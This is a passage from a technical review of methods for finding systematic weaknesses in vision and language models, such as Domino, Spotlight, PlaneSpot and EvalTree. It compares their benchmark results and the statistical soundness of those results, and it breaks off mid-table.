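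For testing a hypothesis, the model's measured accuracy on a group matters more than exactly which examples are in the group. In seven of the 26 groups, a model performed significantly worse than on the whole dataset. SemSlicer's versions of the groups showed the same for all seven, with one false alarm. This is encouraging, but the test was for statistical significance, not a 20-point gap. In a small set of hotel reviews, the measured accuracy on comments about the restaurant was 74.2% when it should have been 63.6%. An error that large could easily change the result of a 20-point test.

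The cost is low enough for routine use. Selecting one group from 6,000 comments took about 13.5 minutes and cost $1.70, while the team estimated that paying people to label the comments would cost $432. A faster check also makes it easier to correct a vague hypothesis. One researcher who tried the tool started by searching for texts related to gender, but many of the results only contained words like "she". The researcher realised they were really interested in imbalances of power, and searching for those gave more useful groups.

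### When the labels are wrong

Mistakes in selecting examples usually make a blind spot look milder than it is. Suppose a model is wrong on 50% of the images in a group and 10% of the others. If only 60% of the selected images belong to the group, the measured error rate is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 10% = 34%, so a serious problem could fall below the threshold.

Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, try to correct for this. They use CLIP to label images with attributes from a fixed list, then search the labels for combinations with high error rates. Let *a* be the share of images labelled as having an attribute that really have it, and *b* the share labelled as lacking it that really lack it. If the error rates for these two sets of images are *e*₁ and *e*₀, the corrected error rate for the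 attribute is

(*b* · *e*₁ − (1 − *a*) · *e*₀) / (*a* + *b* − 1).

In the example, *a* is 0.6 and *e*₁ is 34%. If *b* is 0.95, then *e*₀ is 12%, and the formula gives the true rate of 50%. The team estimates *a* and *b* by checking about 60 images for each label, which is far less work than labelling a whole dataset.

The formula assumes that CLIP's mistakes are unrelated to those of the model under test. This may well be false for a blurred photograph that confuses both, and the team found that the assumption didn't always hold. On CelebA, the correction could help or overshoot. A network actually failed to recognise a person in 69% of the pictures of women in hats. The rate measured with CLIP's labels was 38%, and the correction raised it to 61%. For people in hats without beards, the true rate was 51%, the measured rate 33% and the corrected rate 69%.

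### Comparing reported groups with the worst known ones

Gannamaneni and colleagues also used CelebA's human labels to find the groups on which the network did worst, then compared these with the top group from each of the discovery methods Domino, Spotlight and SVM FD. SVM FD draws a boundary between correct and wrong predictions in CLIP's embedding.

The network had learned to sort pictures into thousands of categories, and the test was whether it chose "person". It did for 94.4% of the 202,599 photographs. Many of its mistakes involved hats, probably because it treated the hat as the main object and chose "artifact". The five worst groups were all people in hats with one other trait: women, people without beards, young people, people without goatees, and people who weren't bald.

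The team measured the overlap between two groups of images by dividing the number of images they share by the number that appear in at least one of them. An overlap of 1 means the groups are identical.

| Method | Images in the top group | Error rate | Overlap with the five worst groups | Share of all false negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 11,726 | 62% | 0.13 to 0.24 | 64% |
| Spotlight | 4,050 | 92% | 0.31 to 0.32 | 33% |
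| SVM FD | 2,642 | 43% | 0.11 to 0.16 | 24% |

Every photograph shows a person, so every mistake is a failure to recognise one (a false negative). Gannamaneni and colleagues argue that Domino's group is too general to be useful, because one idea is unlikely to explain 64% of all the mistakes. Their figures support this. People in hats who weren't bald account for about 38% of the mistakes, so Domino's group must also contain other kinds of failure.

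Spotlight did better than its low overlaps suggest. The largest of the five worst groups has 9,795 images, so Spotlight's group of 4,050 could overlap with it by at most 0.41. The actual overlap of 0.31 implies that about 3,280 of Spotlight's images, or 81%, showed people in hats who weren't bald. The same calculation gives about 36% for Domino. Spotlight had therefore largely isolated the problem with hats, although the team found it hard to tell by eye what set its group apart. SVM FD's overlaps were lower, but its automatic description mentioned hats.

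This comparison is useful because the network's errors arose naturally and the correct groups have names, but it is narrow. The team tested one network and looked only at each method's top group, so Domino could have put the people in hats in its second group and the comparison would have missed it. The five worst groups are variations on one problem, so the five overlaps are closer to one result than to five. The team also wanted to show the advantages of its own method, which the test favored because the method chose from the same list of attributes that defined the correct groups. The test would count a discovery method's finding as a failure if it was a real problem outside that list.

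### Does a successful repair confirm the diagnosis?

Many papers judge reported groups by using them to improve the model, which is what developers ultimately want. But retraining can improve a model even if nobody has correctly identified the problem.

One reason is that extra data usually helps. Chen and colleagues added images from HiBug2's worst slices to the training data of three models, and compared the results with adding the same number of images from HiBug's slices or at random:

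| Task and score | Before | Random images | HiBug | HiBug2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kinds of bear (accuracy) | 0.780 | 0.817 | 0.832 | 0.839 |
| Human poses (average precision) | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.831 | 0.839 |
| Driving scenes (mean average precision) | 0.651 | 0.655 | 0.673 | 0.683 |

Retraining on random images improved the bear classifier by 3.7 points, which is 63% of HiBug2's 5.9-point gain. In driving scenes, random images produced about an eighth of HiBug2's gain. A reader who saw only the scores before and after retraining would credit HiBug2 with the whole gain in both cases. The comparison with random images is a strength of this experiment. It suggests that choosing images by slice helps, especially in driving scenes, but it doesn't establish that the slices' descriptions identify the causes of the errors.

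Chen and colleagues also tried to repair a single slice, of white teddy bears sitting. They trained the classifier further on 20 images from the slice for 20 epochs. Accuracy rose from 0.500 to 0.875 on the slice, and rose slightly on other slices that shared a tag with it. Accuracy fell from 0.829 to 0.791 on slices that shared no tag with it, which the team attributes to overfitting.

All three changes could have a simpler explanation. All 20 training images were of teddy bears, so the classifier may just have become more likely to answer "teddy bear", regardless of colour or position. That would help with white teddy bears, and probably with other teddy bears, while causing more mistakes on real bears. Training on 20 teddy bears of other colours and positions would have tested this, but the experiment did not include that comparison. The slice may also have been small. Scores of exactly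 0.500 and 0.875 are possible with 16 test images, in which case the improvement would be six more correct answers.

The repair experiment for GH-ESD has a different problem. Zhang and colleagues started with an object detector that had trouble with bicycles partly hidden by a person. They trained one copy further on all the training photographs that contained bicycles, and another on the same photographs with GroupDRO, a procedure that gives more weight to groups with high losses. They used GH-ESD's scores to help define the groups. The detector's average precision on bicycles rose from 27.2 to 28.6 after ordinary training and to 33.6 with GroupDRO.

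The five-point difference is large, but the two copies differed in more than the use of GH-ESD. GroupDRO changes how the detector learns from all its groups, and the team also used a learning rate five times higher with it. Either change could have improved the detector even if GH-ESD's diagnosis was wrong. The team could have tested this by shuffling GH-ESD's scores among the photographs and running GroupDRO again at the higher learning rate. If the detector had improved just as much, the improvement would not be evidence for the hypothesis about hidden bicycles. The published scores also cover all bicycles, so we can't tell from them whether the detector got better at finding the hidden ones.

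Comparisons between methods can also be hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues repaired a Waterbirds classifier using the groups found by each of four methods. Accuracy on the worst group afterwards was between 0.889 and 0.904, with standard deviations across ten runs between 0.014 and 0.028, so this test doesn't show which method is best. On CelebA, GH-ESD reached 0.882 and LADDER, a method that uses language models to form slices, reached 0.878, which is also too close to tell. LADDER used a different repair procedure too, training a classifier for each slice and combining their predictions.

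Even with perfect controls, a repair tests the images in a group more than their description. The top images in GH-ESD's "out of focus person" group mostly showed people inside cars. Training on them would probably help the detector find people in cars, but the developers might conclude that blur had been the problem and spend money on blurred photographs for the next version. Researchers who train language models on data chosen to target the models' weaknesses face the same difficulty.

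Measuring accuracy on separate images would catch this mistake. The developers could test the repaired detector on blurred people outdoors and on sharp images of people in cars. If it improved only on the second set, the original description was wrong even though the repair had worked. A repair can also fail when the description is right. For example, a model may fail on tiny, distant pedestrians because the images contain too little detail to recognise them. More training wouldn't help much, and the developers would need a better camera.

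## Does the ranking of methods hold from one benchmark to another?

Rankings of discovery methods only partly hold from one benchmark to another. PlaneSpot came first on synthetic images and on two collections of photographs in tests by the team that designed it. It came last of four methods when another team ran it on dcbench, the public collection of models with errors planted in altered real datasets. Spotlight covered 79% of the blind spots in pictures of simple shapes but only 14% of those in one set of ordinary photographs. Some of these changes have causes that researchers can test, and others are small enough to be due to chance.

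### Planting errors in photographs

Plumb and colleagues tested whether their findings from SpotCheck's synthetic images also held for real ones. They trained models to detect animals, vehicles or furniture in COCO, the collection of everyday photographs that Johnson and colleagues also used in their user study. As in SpotCheck, they planted blind spots by mislabeling every training image that belonged to one. Some blind spots consisted of a single kind of object, such as zebras. Others were more specific because they involved two, such as elephants with people or bicycles without a backpack. They set aside 44,584 photographs for the discovery methods to search.

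The 90 test configurations covered three detection tasks. For each task, ten models had one planted blind spot, ten had two and ten had three. Each blind spot involved either one object or two, chosen at random.

Wrong labels don't always have the intended effect on photographs. A model that sees mislabelled elephants with people also sees correctly labelled elephants alone, and it may apply what it learned from them. Plumb and colleagues therefore kept a configuration only if the model had learned every planted error, meaning that its recall (the share of the target objects it detected) was at least 20 points lower inside the blind spot than outside. This left 65 of the 90:

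| Planted blind spots per model | Configurations kept | Share of learned blind spots that involved two objects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 of 30 | 54% |
| 2 | 20 of 30 | 47% |
| 3 | 19 of 30 | 40% |

Because blind spots are harder to find in photographs, the team lowered the thresholds for precision and recall from 0.8 to 0.5. Every method still had a lower discovery rate than on synthetic images. PlaneSpot found 0.48 of the planted blind spots, Domino 0.38, Spotlight 0.14 and Barlow 0.09, with standard errors between 0.03 and 0.05. PlaneSpot's rate on SpotCheck was 0.85 in the 2022 version of the paper and 0.88 in the expanded one.

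### How failed planting mixed up two effects

The team also wanted to know whether blind spots are harder to find when a model has more of them or when they are more specific. The 65 configurations can't answer either question directly, as the last column of the table shows. If planting had always worked, about half of the blind spots in each row would have involved two objects, but the share fell as the number of blind spots rose.

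Two-object blind spots make up a larger share of the blind spots in models with only one than in models with three. Suppose a method finds 60% of single-object blind spots and 30% of two-object ones, however many the model has. Its average would be about 44% on models with one blind spot and 48% on models with three, so it would appear to do better on models with more blind spots even though their number has no effect. The same imbalance makes specificity look less important than it is, because models with only one blind spot are otherwise easier.

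Plumb and colleagues corrected this by building two further pools of configurations, each of which varied one factor and held the other constant:

- To test the number of blind spots, they used only single-object ones. They first found 22 kinds of object that a model would learn as a blind spot on its own. They then compared 22 models with one of these, 30 with two and 30 with three.
- To test specificity, they gave every model exactly one blind spot. They compared the 22 single-object blind spots with 48 two-object ones, after dropping 12 that the models had failed to learn.

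Discovery rates generally fell as the number of blind spots rose, and all four methods were worse at finding two-object blind spots. Both results match those from SpotCheck, except that Spotlight handled blind spots that were more specific there.

Of the two leading methods, Domino found more blind spots than PlaneSpot in the extra pools when a model had only one and it involved a single object. They did about equally well when the one blind spot involved two objects, and PlaneSpot found more when a model had several. In the main pool, 39 of the 65 models had two or three blind spots, which favored PlaneSpot.

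A different mix of models could have reversed the order. Suppose PlaneSpot finds 60% of blind spots in models with a single blind spot and 50% in models with several, while Domino finds 70% and 35%. If 40% of the models have a single blind spot, PlaneSpot leads 54% to 49%. If 80% do, Domino leads 63% to 58%. The overall winner on such a benchmark therefore depends partly on the proportions its designers chose and on which planted errors the models learned.

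### A second collection of photographs

The team ran a smaller experiment on OpenImages, another large collection of photographs. The models had to tell birds from other animals, and each blind spot was a kind of bird, such as chickens or swans. The team planned 49 configurations, each with one to three blind spots, and reports that it planted them successfully in 48. It kept the precision threshold at 0.5 but lowered the recall threshold to 0.3, so a method had to find less of each blind spot than on COCO.

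PlaneSpot had a discovery rate of 0.61, Domino 0.57, Spotlight 0.56 and Barlow 0.39, with standard errors of 0.04 or 0.05. Plumb and colleagues note that this ranking matches the one on COCO, but the gaps between methods are very different. Spotlight was 24 points behind Domino on COCO and only one point behind in this experiment. The experiment gives good evidence that Barlow does worst on this task, but almost none about the order of the other three.

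### What happened when other teams ran the methods

Yu and colleagues compared their own method, MCSD, with three older ones on the 886 public configurations in dcbench. They scored each method on the planted group where the model did worst. Mean precision-at-10 was:

| Planted cause | MCSD | Domino | Spotlight | PlaneSpot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading correlation | 47.4% | 36.2% | 32.3% | 26.1% |
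| Rare subclass | 61.1% | 52.5% | 28.7% | 18.1% |
| Noisy labels | 60.6% | 51.7% | 43.2% | 29.4% |

The methods ranked in the same order for all three causes, including when the team used precision-at-25 or average precision. PlaneSpot ranked last every time, although it had ranked first on SpotCheck and COCO.

The ranking below MCSD varied more in the team's case studies of models without planted errors, which compared the methods by how compact their reported groups were. Domino came second on photographs of faces. On chest X-rays, PlaneSpot came second for ill patients and Spotlight for healthy ones.

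Wang and colleagues had earlier tested their method, InfEmbed, against Domino on dcbench. Both teams report precision-at-10 for the same three causes in photographs, but their figures for Domino differ considerably:

| Planted cause | Domino, as run by Wang and colleagues | Domino, as run by Yu and colleagues | InfEmbed's lead over Domino | MCSD's lead over Domino |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare subclass | 40% | 52.5% | 25 points | 8.6 points |
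| Misleading correlation | 45% | 36.2% | 10 points | 11.2 points |
| Noisy labels | 60% | 51.7% | 7 points | 8.9 points |

Rare subclasses were the hardest type for Domino in one paper and the easiest in the other. The two teams may have used different configurations, since Wang and colleagues describe a benchmark of 1,235 configurations and Yu and colleagues found 886 publicly available. Scoring only the worst planted group may also have changed the results.

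These differences make it risky to combine the two papers' results. Ranking the methods by their raw scores puts InfEmbed above MCSD for all three causes, but ranking them by their lead over Domino puts MCSD ahead for two of the three. Neither ranking is sound, because neither paper compared the two methods directly.

Such discrepancies are common in machine learning. *Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 107 papers that examined evaluations in many parts of the field. In one example from reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error, researchers ran three implementations of the same algorithm on the same task. The best earned an average reward of nearly 2,000, and the others no more than about 500.

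Spotlight did much worse in the newest rerun, by Konforti and colleagues in 2026, which tested the methods on four datasets with three models each. Its precision-at-10 was between 0 and 0.25 in all 12 cases. K-means, which ignores the model's errors, beat it in nine of them and tied with it in two. Konforti and colleagues suggest that high loss alone does little to separate one kind of failure from another. This seems plausible, but Spotlight uses loss in the same way on SpotCheck, where it nearly matched the best method.

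Their results also show that an order can change while the dataset, the score and the people running the test all stay the same. On MetaShift, a set of photographs of cats and dogs, the team compared Domino with GEORGE:

| Model under test | Domino | GEORGE |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Concept model, parts trained one after the other | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Concept model, parts trained together | 0.86 | 0.84 |

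Training the concept bottleneck models' concept and class predictors together, instead of one after the other, reduced GEORGE's clear lead to a near tie.

### The rankings side by side

The table below puts the main comparisons together, including the user study. A dash means that the team didn't test the method.

| Test | Score | PlaneSpot | Domino | Spotlight | Barlow | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
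| SpotCheck (Plumb and colleagues) | Discovery rate, thresholds 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.43 | – |
| COCO (Plumb and colleagues) | Discovery rate, thresholds 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.14 | 0.09 | – |
| OpenImages (Plumb and colleagues) | Discovery rate, thresholds 0.5 and 0.3 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.39 | – |
| Domino's own tests, rare and noisy errors in photographs (Eyuboglu and colleagues) | Precision-at-10 | – | 0.64 | 0.31 at most | – | GEORGE about 0.31 |
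| dcbench, three causes (Yu and colleagues) | Precision-at-10 | 0.18 to 0.29 | 0.36 to 0.53 | 0.29 to 0.43 | – | MCSD 0.47 to 0.61 |
| Four datasets, 2026 (Konforti and colleagues) | Precision-at-10 | – | 0.41 to 0.86 | 0 to 0.25 | – | CB-SLICE 0.78 to 1.00 |
| User study (Johnson and colleagues) | Correct hypotheses | 49% | 73% | – | – | Random errors 35% |

PlaneSpot ranks first in three rows, but ranks behind Domino in the user study and last on dcbench. The user study and the COCO experiment used photographs from the same collection, yet Domino led in the user study and PlaneSpot led in the COCO experiment. The errors in the user study arose naturally, while those in the COCO experiment came from wrong labels.

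In every row except the last, the testers' own method won. This need not mean that anyone deliberately favored their own method, because researchers design a method around the failures they consider important and are likely to build a benchmark around the same failures. The user study is the exception. Domino did better than PlaneSpot, even though all four researchers who ran the study had also worked on PlaneSpot.

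Looking only at methods that the testers didn't design reduces this problem. Domino and Spotlight are the pair most often compared this way. Spotlight did better on synthetic shapes, while Domino did better on COCO, for all three causes on dcbench, and in all 12 cases in the 2026 rerun. They were nearly tied on OpenImages. The dcbench rerun is the only test in the table that compared PlaneSpot and Domino without involving the designers of either, and Domino did better. In the same team's case studies, PlaneSpot's groups were more compact than Domino's on chest X-rays, but less compact on faces and online comments.

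### Is 0.48 clearly better than 0.38?

PlaneSpot's lead on COCO looks substantial, but 65 configurations are a small sample. Each discovery rate has a standard error of 0.05. If the two results were independent, the standard error of their difference would be

√(0.05² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.071.

PlaneSpot's lead of 0.10 over Domino is only 1.4 times its standard error. Two equally good methods would score at least that far apart by chance about 16% of the time. The 95% confidence interval for the lead runs from −0.04 to 0.24, so Domino could be slightly better or PlaneSpot much better.

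The two results aren't independent, however, because both methods searched the same 65 models. Some of those models were probably hard for both methods, for example because they had three blind spots. That shared difficulty adds to the standard error of each average but cancels out when researchers compare the methods model by model. The correct formula subtracts a term for the correlation ρ between the two methods' scores across the models:

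standard error of the difference = √(*s*₁² + *s*₂² − 2ρ*s*₁*s*₂),

where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two standard errors. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard error of the lead falls to 0.05, and chance would produce a lead this large about 5% of the time. With a correlation of 0.8, chance would do so about 0.2% of the time. The published averages don't include the correlation, so they can't settle which method did better.

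An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose 100 models each have one blind spot, and method A finds 48 of them while method B finds 38. Two very different sets of results would give these totals:

| | Overlapping successes | Mostly separate successes |
|---|---|---|
| Both methods find the blind spot | 38 | 14 |
| Only A finds it | 10 | 34 |
| Only B finds it | 0 | 24 |
| Neither finds it | 52 | 28 |

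When the successes overlap, method A finds everything method B finds and ten more. If the methods were equally good, all ten disagreements would favour the same method only 0.2% of the time. When the successes are mostly separate, the disagreements split 34 to 24, and equally good methods would produce a split at least that uneven about 24% of the time. A developer could drop method B in the first case but should run both methods in the second.

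When researchers run several methods on the same models, they can do a paired analysis without collecting more data. For each model, they subtract one method's score from another's, then calculate the average and standard error of those differences. Wang and colleagues come closest to doing this. They report that InfEmbed outperformed Domino in 1,219 of 1,235 configurations, which would be far stronger evidence than its higher averages. But the count is surprisingly high, because InfEmbed's average lead for correlations in X-rays was only 2 points, and scores based on ten images should produce many ties.

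More configurations would also help. If the methods' results were uncorrelated, a team would need about 255 models like those in the COCO experiment for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points.

Some differences in the large table are clear even without a paired analysis. Spotlight leads Domino by 15 points on SpotCheck, which is three times the standard error of the difference. On COCO, Domino leads Spotlight by 24 points, nearly four times the standard error. The ranking of these two methods therefore does reverse between the two benchmarks. PlaneSpot's narrow leads on COCO and OpenImages are much less certain.

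PlaneSpot's loss to Domino on dcbench is also too large to be chance. On the 118 configurations with rare subclasses, Domino led by 34 points (0.34). Yu and colleagues give no standard errors for these averages, but because scores lie between 0 and 1, each average can have a standard error of at most about 0.046. The standard error of the difference can't exceed the sum of the two, about 0.092, and Domino's lead is 3.7 times that. This calculation is somewhat optimistic because configurations that share images or attributes aren't fully independent, but the margin is very large.

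### Does the embedding explain the reversals?

Plumb and colleagues suspected that Domino had done badly on synthetic shapes because CLIP suits photographs better than drawings. To test this, they kept Domino's clustering step and gave it the tested model's own embedding, which Spotlight also uses:

| Method on SpotCheck | Embedding | Discovery rate | False discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | CLIP | 0.64 | 0.07 |
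| Domino, modified | The tested model's own | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| Spotlight | The tested model's own | 0.79 | 0.09 |

The change removed Spotlight's entire lead. This is good evidence that Domino ranked low on SpotCheck because of its embedding rather than its clustering.

On photographs, the tested model's own embedding had the opposite effect. In tests by Eyuboglu and colleagues, it scored nearly 15 points lower than CLIP's, though the gap was much smaller for planted correlations. The better embedding for Domino therefore depends on the images and the cause of the errors, and the SpotCheck result alone is not enough to choose one.

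The embedding can't fully explain Spotlight's fall from 0.79 to 0.14, however. PlaneSpot and Spotlight both used the tested model's own embedding on COCO, and PlaneSpot's discovery rate was 34 points higher, so the embedding must have contained enough information to find many blind spots that Spotlight missed. Spotlight's search for round regions or its settings may also have contributed to the fall.

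The embedding also can't explain the ranking on dcbench, because Yu and colleagues used CLIP for all the methods. Domino scored 52.5% on rare subclasses and PlaneSpot 18.1%. PlaneSpot might have scored higher in that rerun with the embedding its designers chose instead of CLIP, but results from Domino's designers suggest that this is unlikely for rare subclasses.

### How much do the settings matter?

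Every method has a setting that someone must choose. Plumb and colleagues tried several values of each method's main setting on 20 SpotCheck configurations that they kept separate from the main test:

| Method | Main setting | Values tried | Discovery rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | Weight of the model's confidence | 0, 0.025, 0.05, 0.1 | 0.57, 0.95, 0.88, 0.87 |
| Spotlight | Minimum region size | 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 4% | 0.49, 0.88, 0.88, 0.48 |
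| Domino | Weight of labels and predictions | 5, 10, 15, 20 | 0.48, 0.72, 0.70, 0.60 |
| Barlow | Maximum depth of the decision tree | 3, 6, 9, 11 | 0.07, 0.27, 0.43, 0.48 |

The table leaves out some of the depths the team tried for Barlow. The choice of setting changed a method's discovery rate by 24 to 41 points, which is more than the difference between PlaneSpot and Spotlight on any test except COCO. With a minimum region size of 0.5%, Spotlight would have been about level with Barlow.

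The team could pick the best values because they knew every blind spot, so these results may be better than a developer would get. How much better depends on the method. Spotlight's designers recommend a minimum size of 2% for images, and Domino's designers use a weight of 10. Both values were among the best here, so a developer who used them would have done just as well on average.

Barlow covered only 7% of the blind spots when its trees were kept to its designers' limit of three questions, probably because such a short tree can rarely isolate a combination of five to seven features. The tuned version still scored low, even though it used trees up to 11 questions deep, whose rules would be much harder to read.

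All four methods did worse on the 100 main configurations than on the 20 used for tuning. In the expanded version of the paper, PlaneSpot fell from 0.95 to 0.88, Spotlight from 0.88 to 0.79, Domino from 0.72 to 0.64 and Barlow from 0.48 to 0.43. Scores normally fall when researchers have picked the best of several results from a small sample, because the best result is often partly lucky. The 20 tuning configurations may also have been easier.

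For photographs, Plumb and colleagues had no equivalent way to tune the methods for each configuration, and they acknowledge that their settings were probably not the best. On OpenImages, they reused the settings from the main experiments. A method that is sensitive to its settings could drop several places in the ranking for this reason alone. Spotlight is a likely candidate, since doubling or halving its minimum size beyond the good range lowered its score on SpotCheck by about 40 points.

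Liao and colleagues describe a similar problem in metric learning, which trains networks to place similar inputs close together. When several teams reran competing methods with the same type of network and the same tuning effort, the best methods differed only marginally. Most of the progress reported in earlier papers had come from better networks and unequal tuning. Discovery methods haven't had a comparable test across several benchmarks, so it is unclear how much of the table above would hold up in one.

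### Thresholds and the number of groups

The scoring rules also changed between tests. Spotlight's discovery rate was 0.14 on COCO and 0.56 on OpenImages, where a method had to find only 30% of a blind spot instead of 50%. The lower threshold should help Spotlight in particular, because on SpotCheck it often found part of the blind spots that it failed to cover.

But Barlow's score also rose, from 0.09 to 0.39, and the OpenImages experiment had only single-object blind spots, which are easier to find. The lower threshold may therefore explain only part of Spotlight's improvement. Scoring the COCO groups again with a recall threshold of 0.3 would test this without any new training.

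The number of groups scored per method may partly explain PlaneSpot's low rank on dcbench. Plumb and colleagues allowed each method ten groups, while Yu and colleagues seem to have scored only one. PlaneSpot ranks its groups by error rate multiplied by number of errors, so a large group with a moderate error rate can come first. If the planted error is in the second or third group, PlaneSpot gets credit only when the test allows more than one group.

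A case study on photographs of people with blond hair fits this explanation. The model's accuracy was 76.4% on all these photographs, 34.6% on the group that Yu and colleagues took from Domino, and 68.4% on the group they took from PlaneSpot. The model may have done better on the PlaneSpot group because of PlaneSpot's ranking rule, or because of a confidence weight that suits synthetic shapes but not CLIP embeddings of faces. Scoring PlaneSpot's other groups would help to show which cause is more likely.

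### What carries over and what doesn't

Findings about what makes a blind spot hard to find have been more consistent across benchmarks than the rankings. On both SpotCheck and COCO, methods had more trouble when a model had several blind spots, and more specific blind spots were generally harder to find. Making PlaneSpot's two-dimensional map with PCA instead of its usual technique also lowered the discovery rate by 15 points on both benchmarks (from 0.48 to 0.33 on COCO).

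These results are limited because the same team obtained all of them, mostly on the same small type of network, and always planted errors by using wrong labels. They are good evidence that the effects don't depend on the images being synthetic, but weaker evidence about errors that arise for other reasons.

Not every claim about which errors are hardest to detect carries over. The Domino paper found that rare subclasses were generally the hardest type. In the rerun by Yu and colleagues, this was true for Spotlight and PlaneSpot, but Domino and MCSD had their highest precision on rare subclasses.

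Raw scores transfer least well between benchmarks. Plumb and colleagues warn against treating a discovery rate on SpotCheck as an estimate of performance on more realistic images. PlaneSpot's rate was 40 points lower on COCO than on SpotCheck, and Spotlight's was 65 points lower, even though the standard for counting a discovery was lower on COCO.

Large differences between methods are more reliable than small ones, as long as the images are of a similar kind. Barlow was last in all three tests that included it. A developer who works with photographs has fairly good grounds to prefer Domino to Spotlight, because three unrelated teams found Domino ahead on photographs. The choice between Domino and PlaneSpot is much less clear, since it seems to depend on how many blind spots the model has, which the developer doesn't know in advance. Running both takes little time. On 3,056 photographs of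 faces, Yu and colleagues measured 1.3 seconds for Domino and 7.1 seconds for PlaneSpot. Most of the time would go to looking through two sets of groups and checking the possible blind spots.

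## How are methods for text and language models evaluated?

Discovery methods for text classifiers return groups of examples, as methods for images do, so researchers can reuse many of the same tests. Methods for language models more often return written descriptions of weaknesses. To score these descriptions, researchers usually use a second language model, the judge, to match each one to the questions it covers, so the judge's mistakes affect the score.

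### A benchmark for text classifiers

Hua, Jin and colleagues introduced a benchmark, DEIM, and a discovery method, Edisa, in *Discover, Explain, Improve* (2023). They trained three kinds of text classifier (BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA) on nine datasets, with tasks such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or a comment is toxic.

Like Domino, Edisa fits a mixture model, but it also uses an "error distance", the correct answer minus the classifier's confidence. If a classifier gives a toxic comment a 30% chance of being toxic, the error distance for that class is 0.7. Edisa can therefore separate confident mistakes from narrow ones, whereas Domino treats predictions as categories.

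In the first part of DEIM, a method learns from labelled validation data and then flags test examples that the classifier is likely to get wrong, without seeing their labels. The score is the share of flagged examples that really are mistakes:

| Classifier | Edisa | Domino | Least confident predictions | Random examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 63% | 51% | 51% | 31% |
| RoBERTa | 57% | 47% | 50% | 32% |
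| ELECTRA | 51% | 38% | 47% | 18% |

Domino did no better than a list of the classifier's least confident predictions, which requires no discovery method. Edisa did better than both, but the score doesn't penalise missed errors. On the grammar task with ELECTRA, Edisa flagged only 6 of 1,043 sentences, and the classifier got 3 of those wrong. If the random sample is representative, the classifier made about 144 mistakes in total. The score also doesn't reward grouping together mistakes that share a feature.

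The second part tests whether a method can find a known kind of error. The team chose a feature, such as negation, and mixed misclassified texts that had it with an equal number of random texts. The average F1 was 29.2% for Edisa and 28.1% for Domino. Edisa led on seven of the nine datasets.

These scores are surprisingly low. If half of the texts are targets, a method that returned every text would have a precision of at least 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of at least 67%. The published description of the test is probably incomplete, so I would give little weight to a one-point difference.

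The third part uses the groups to improve the classifier, for example by reversing its prediction on every flagged text. With two classes, this helps only if more than half of the flagged predictions are wrong. If 63 of 100 are wrong, reversing them corrects those 63 but makes 37 correct ones wrong. The test therefore largely repeats the first one. With Edisa, accuracy rose by an average of 2.8 points for BERT and 2.9 for RoBERTa, but fell by 0.2 for ELECTRA. For BERT, most of the gain came from two of the three datasets of toxic comments.

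Hua and colleagues acknowledge that Edisa works only on classifiers with this type of architecture, not on models like GPT that generate text. DEIM also assumes that a single feature can describe each group.

### From groups to written weaknesses

Text generation is harder to analyse than classification because it has far more possible outputs. *BehaviorBox* (2025) notes that earlier methods mostly dealt with images and a few narrow language tasks, such as sentiment analysis.

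Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *EvalTree*, define the output for a language model as a weakness profile, a list of skills on which the model does poorly. They compared three ways to produce one:

- TextDiff shows GPT-4o 50 questions that the tested model got wrong and 50 that it got right, and prompts it for 20 possible weaknesses. It keeps those on which the model has the lowest accuracy.
- QualEval has GPT-4o mini condense the whole benchmark into 20 skills, assigns each question to two of them, and reports the skills with the lowest accuracy.
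- EvalTree has GPT-4o mini name the skill that each question requires. It repeatedly clusters these names into a tree, from broad skills to narrow ones, and reports branches where accuracy is significantly below a chosen threshold.

EvalTree reports a branch only if accuracy is also significantly below the threshold in each of the branch's larger sub-branches. Otherwise, it might report "algebra" when the model's accuracy is low only in abstract algebra.

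The competing methods differed slightly from the originals. TextDiff was built to describe differences between any two sets of texts, and Zeng and colleagues wrote their own version of QualEval because its code wasn't public.

### Low scores on matching questions

The first of the three assessments in *EvalTree* measures the tested model's accuracy on new questions that match each named weakness. For a profile *W*, the score is

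(1/|*W*|) Σ *F*(*A*(*w*)),

where *A*(*w*) is the set of test questions that the judge, GPT-4o mini, matches to weakness *w*, and *F* is the model's accuracy on them. A lower score is better.

Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 48.7% of the test questions in MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems. Its average accuracy was about 35% across the ten weaknesses that TextDiff listed and 38% across the ten that QualEval listed. Zeng and colleagues found that models consistently scored lowest on the weaknesses that EvalTree listed, both on MATH and on WildChat10K, a set of 10,000 real requests to a chatbot.

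Some of the individual accuracies may be based on very few questions. For example, the model's accuracy on TextDiff's "complex trigonometric equations and identities" was 11.11%, which could be one correct answer out of nine.

The comparison also gave EvalTree more chances to succeed. For each minimum profile length, the team plotted the lowest test accuracy among each method's profiles of at least that length. Different thresholds can give EvalTree several profiles of the same length, while the other two methods have only one per length. The score also can't show which weaknesses a profile missed.

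### Ten invented weaknesses

To measure coverage, Zeng and colleagues simulated the results of a model whose weaknesses they had chosen. They wrote ten for each benchmark, such as solving polynomial equations with Vieta's formulas, which relate an equation's roots to its coefficients. The judge decided which questions involved each weakness. The simulated model then answered each question correctly with probability

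*p* · *d*ᵐ,

where *m* is the number of weaknesses the question involves. The team set *p* at 0.7 and *d* at 0.2, 0.4 or 0.5. With *d* = 0.2, the model gets 70% of ordinary questions right, 14% of those that involve one weakness and 2.8% of those that involve two.

Precision is the average share of each reported weakness's questions that involve any invented weakness. Recall is the average share of each invented weakness's questions that the profile covers. On MATH with *d* = 0.2 and ten reported weaknesses, the results were:

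| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
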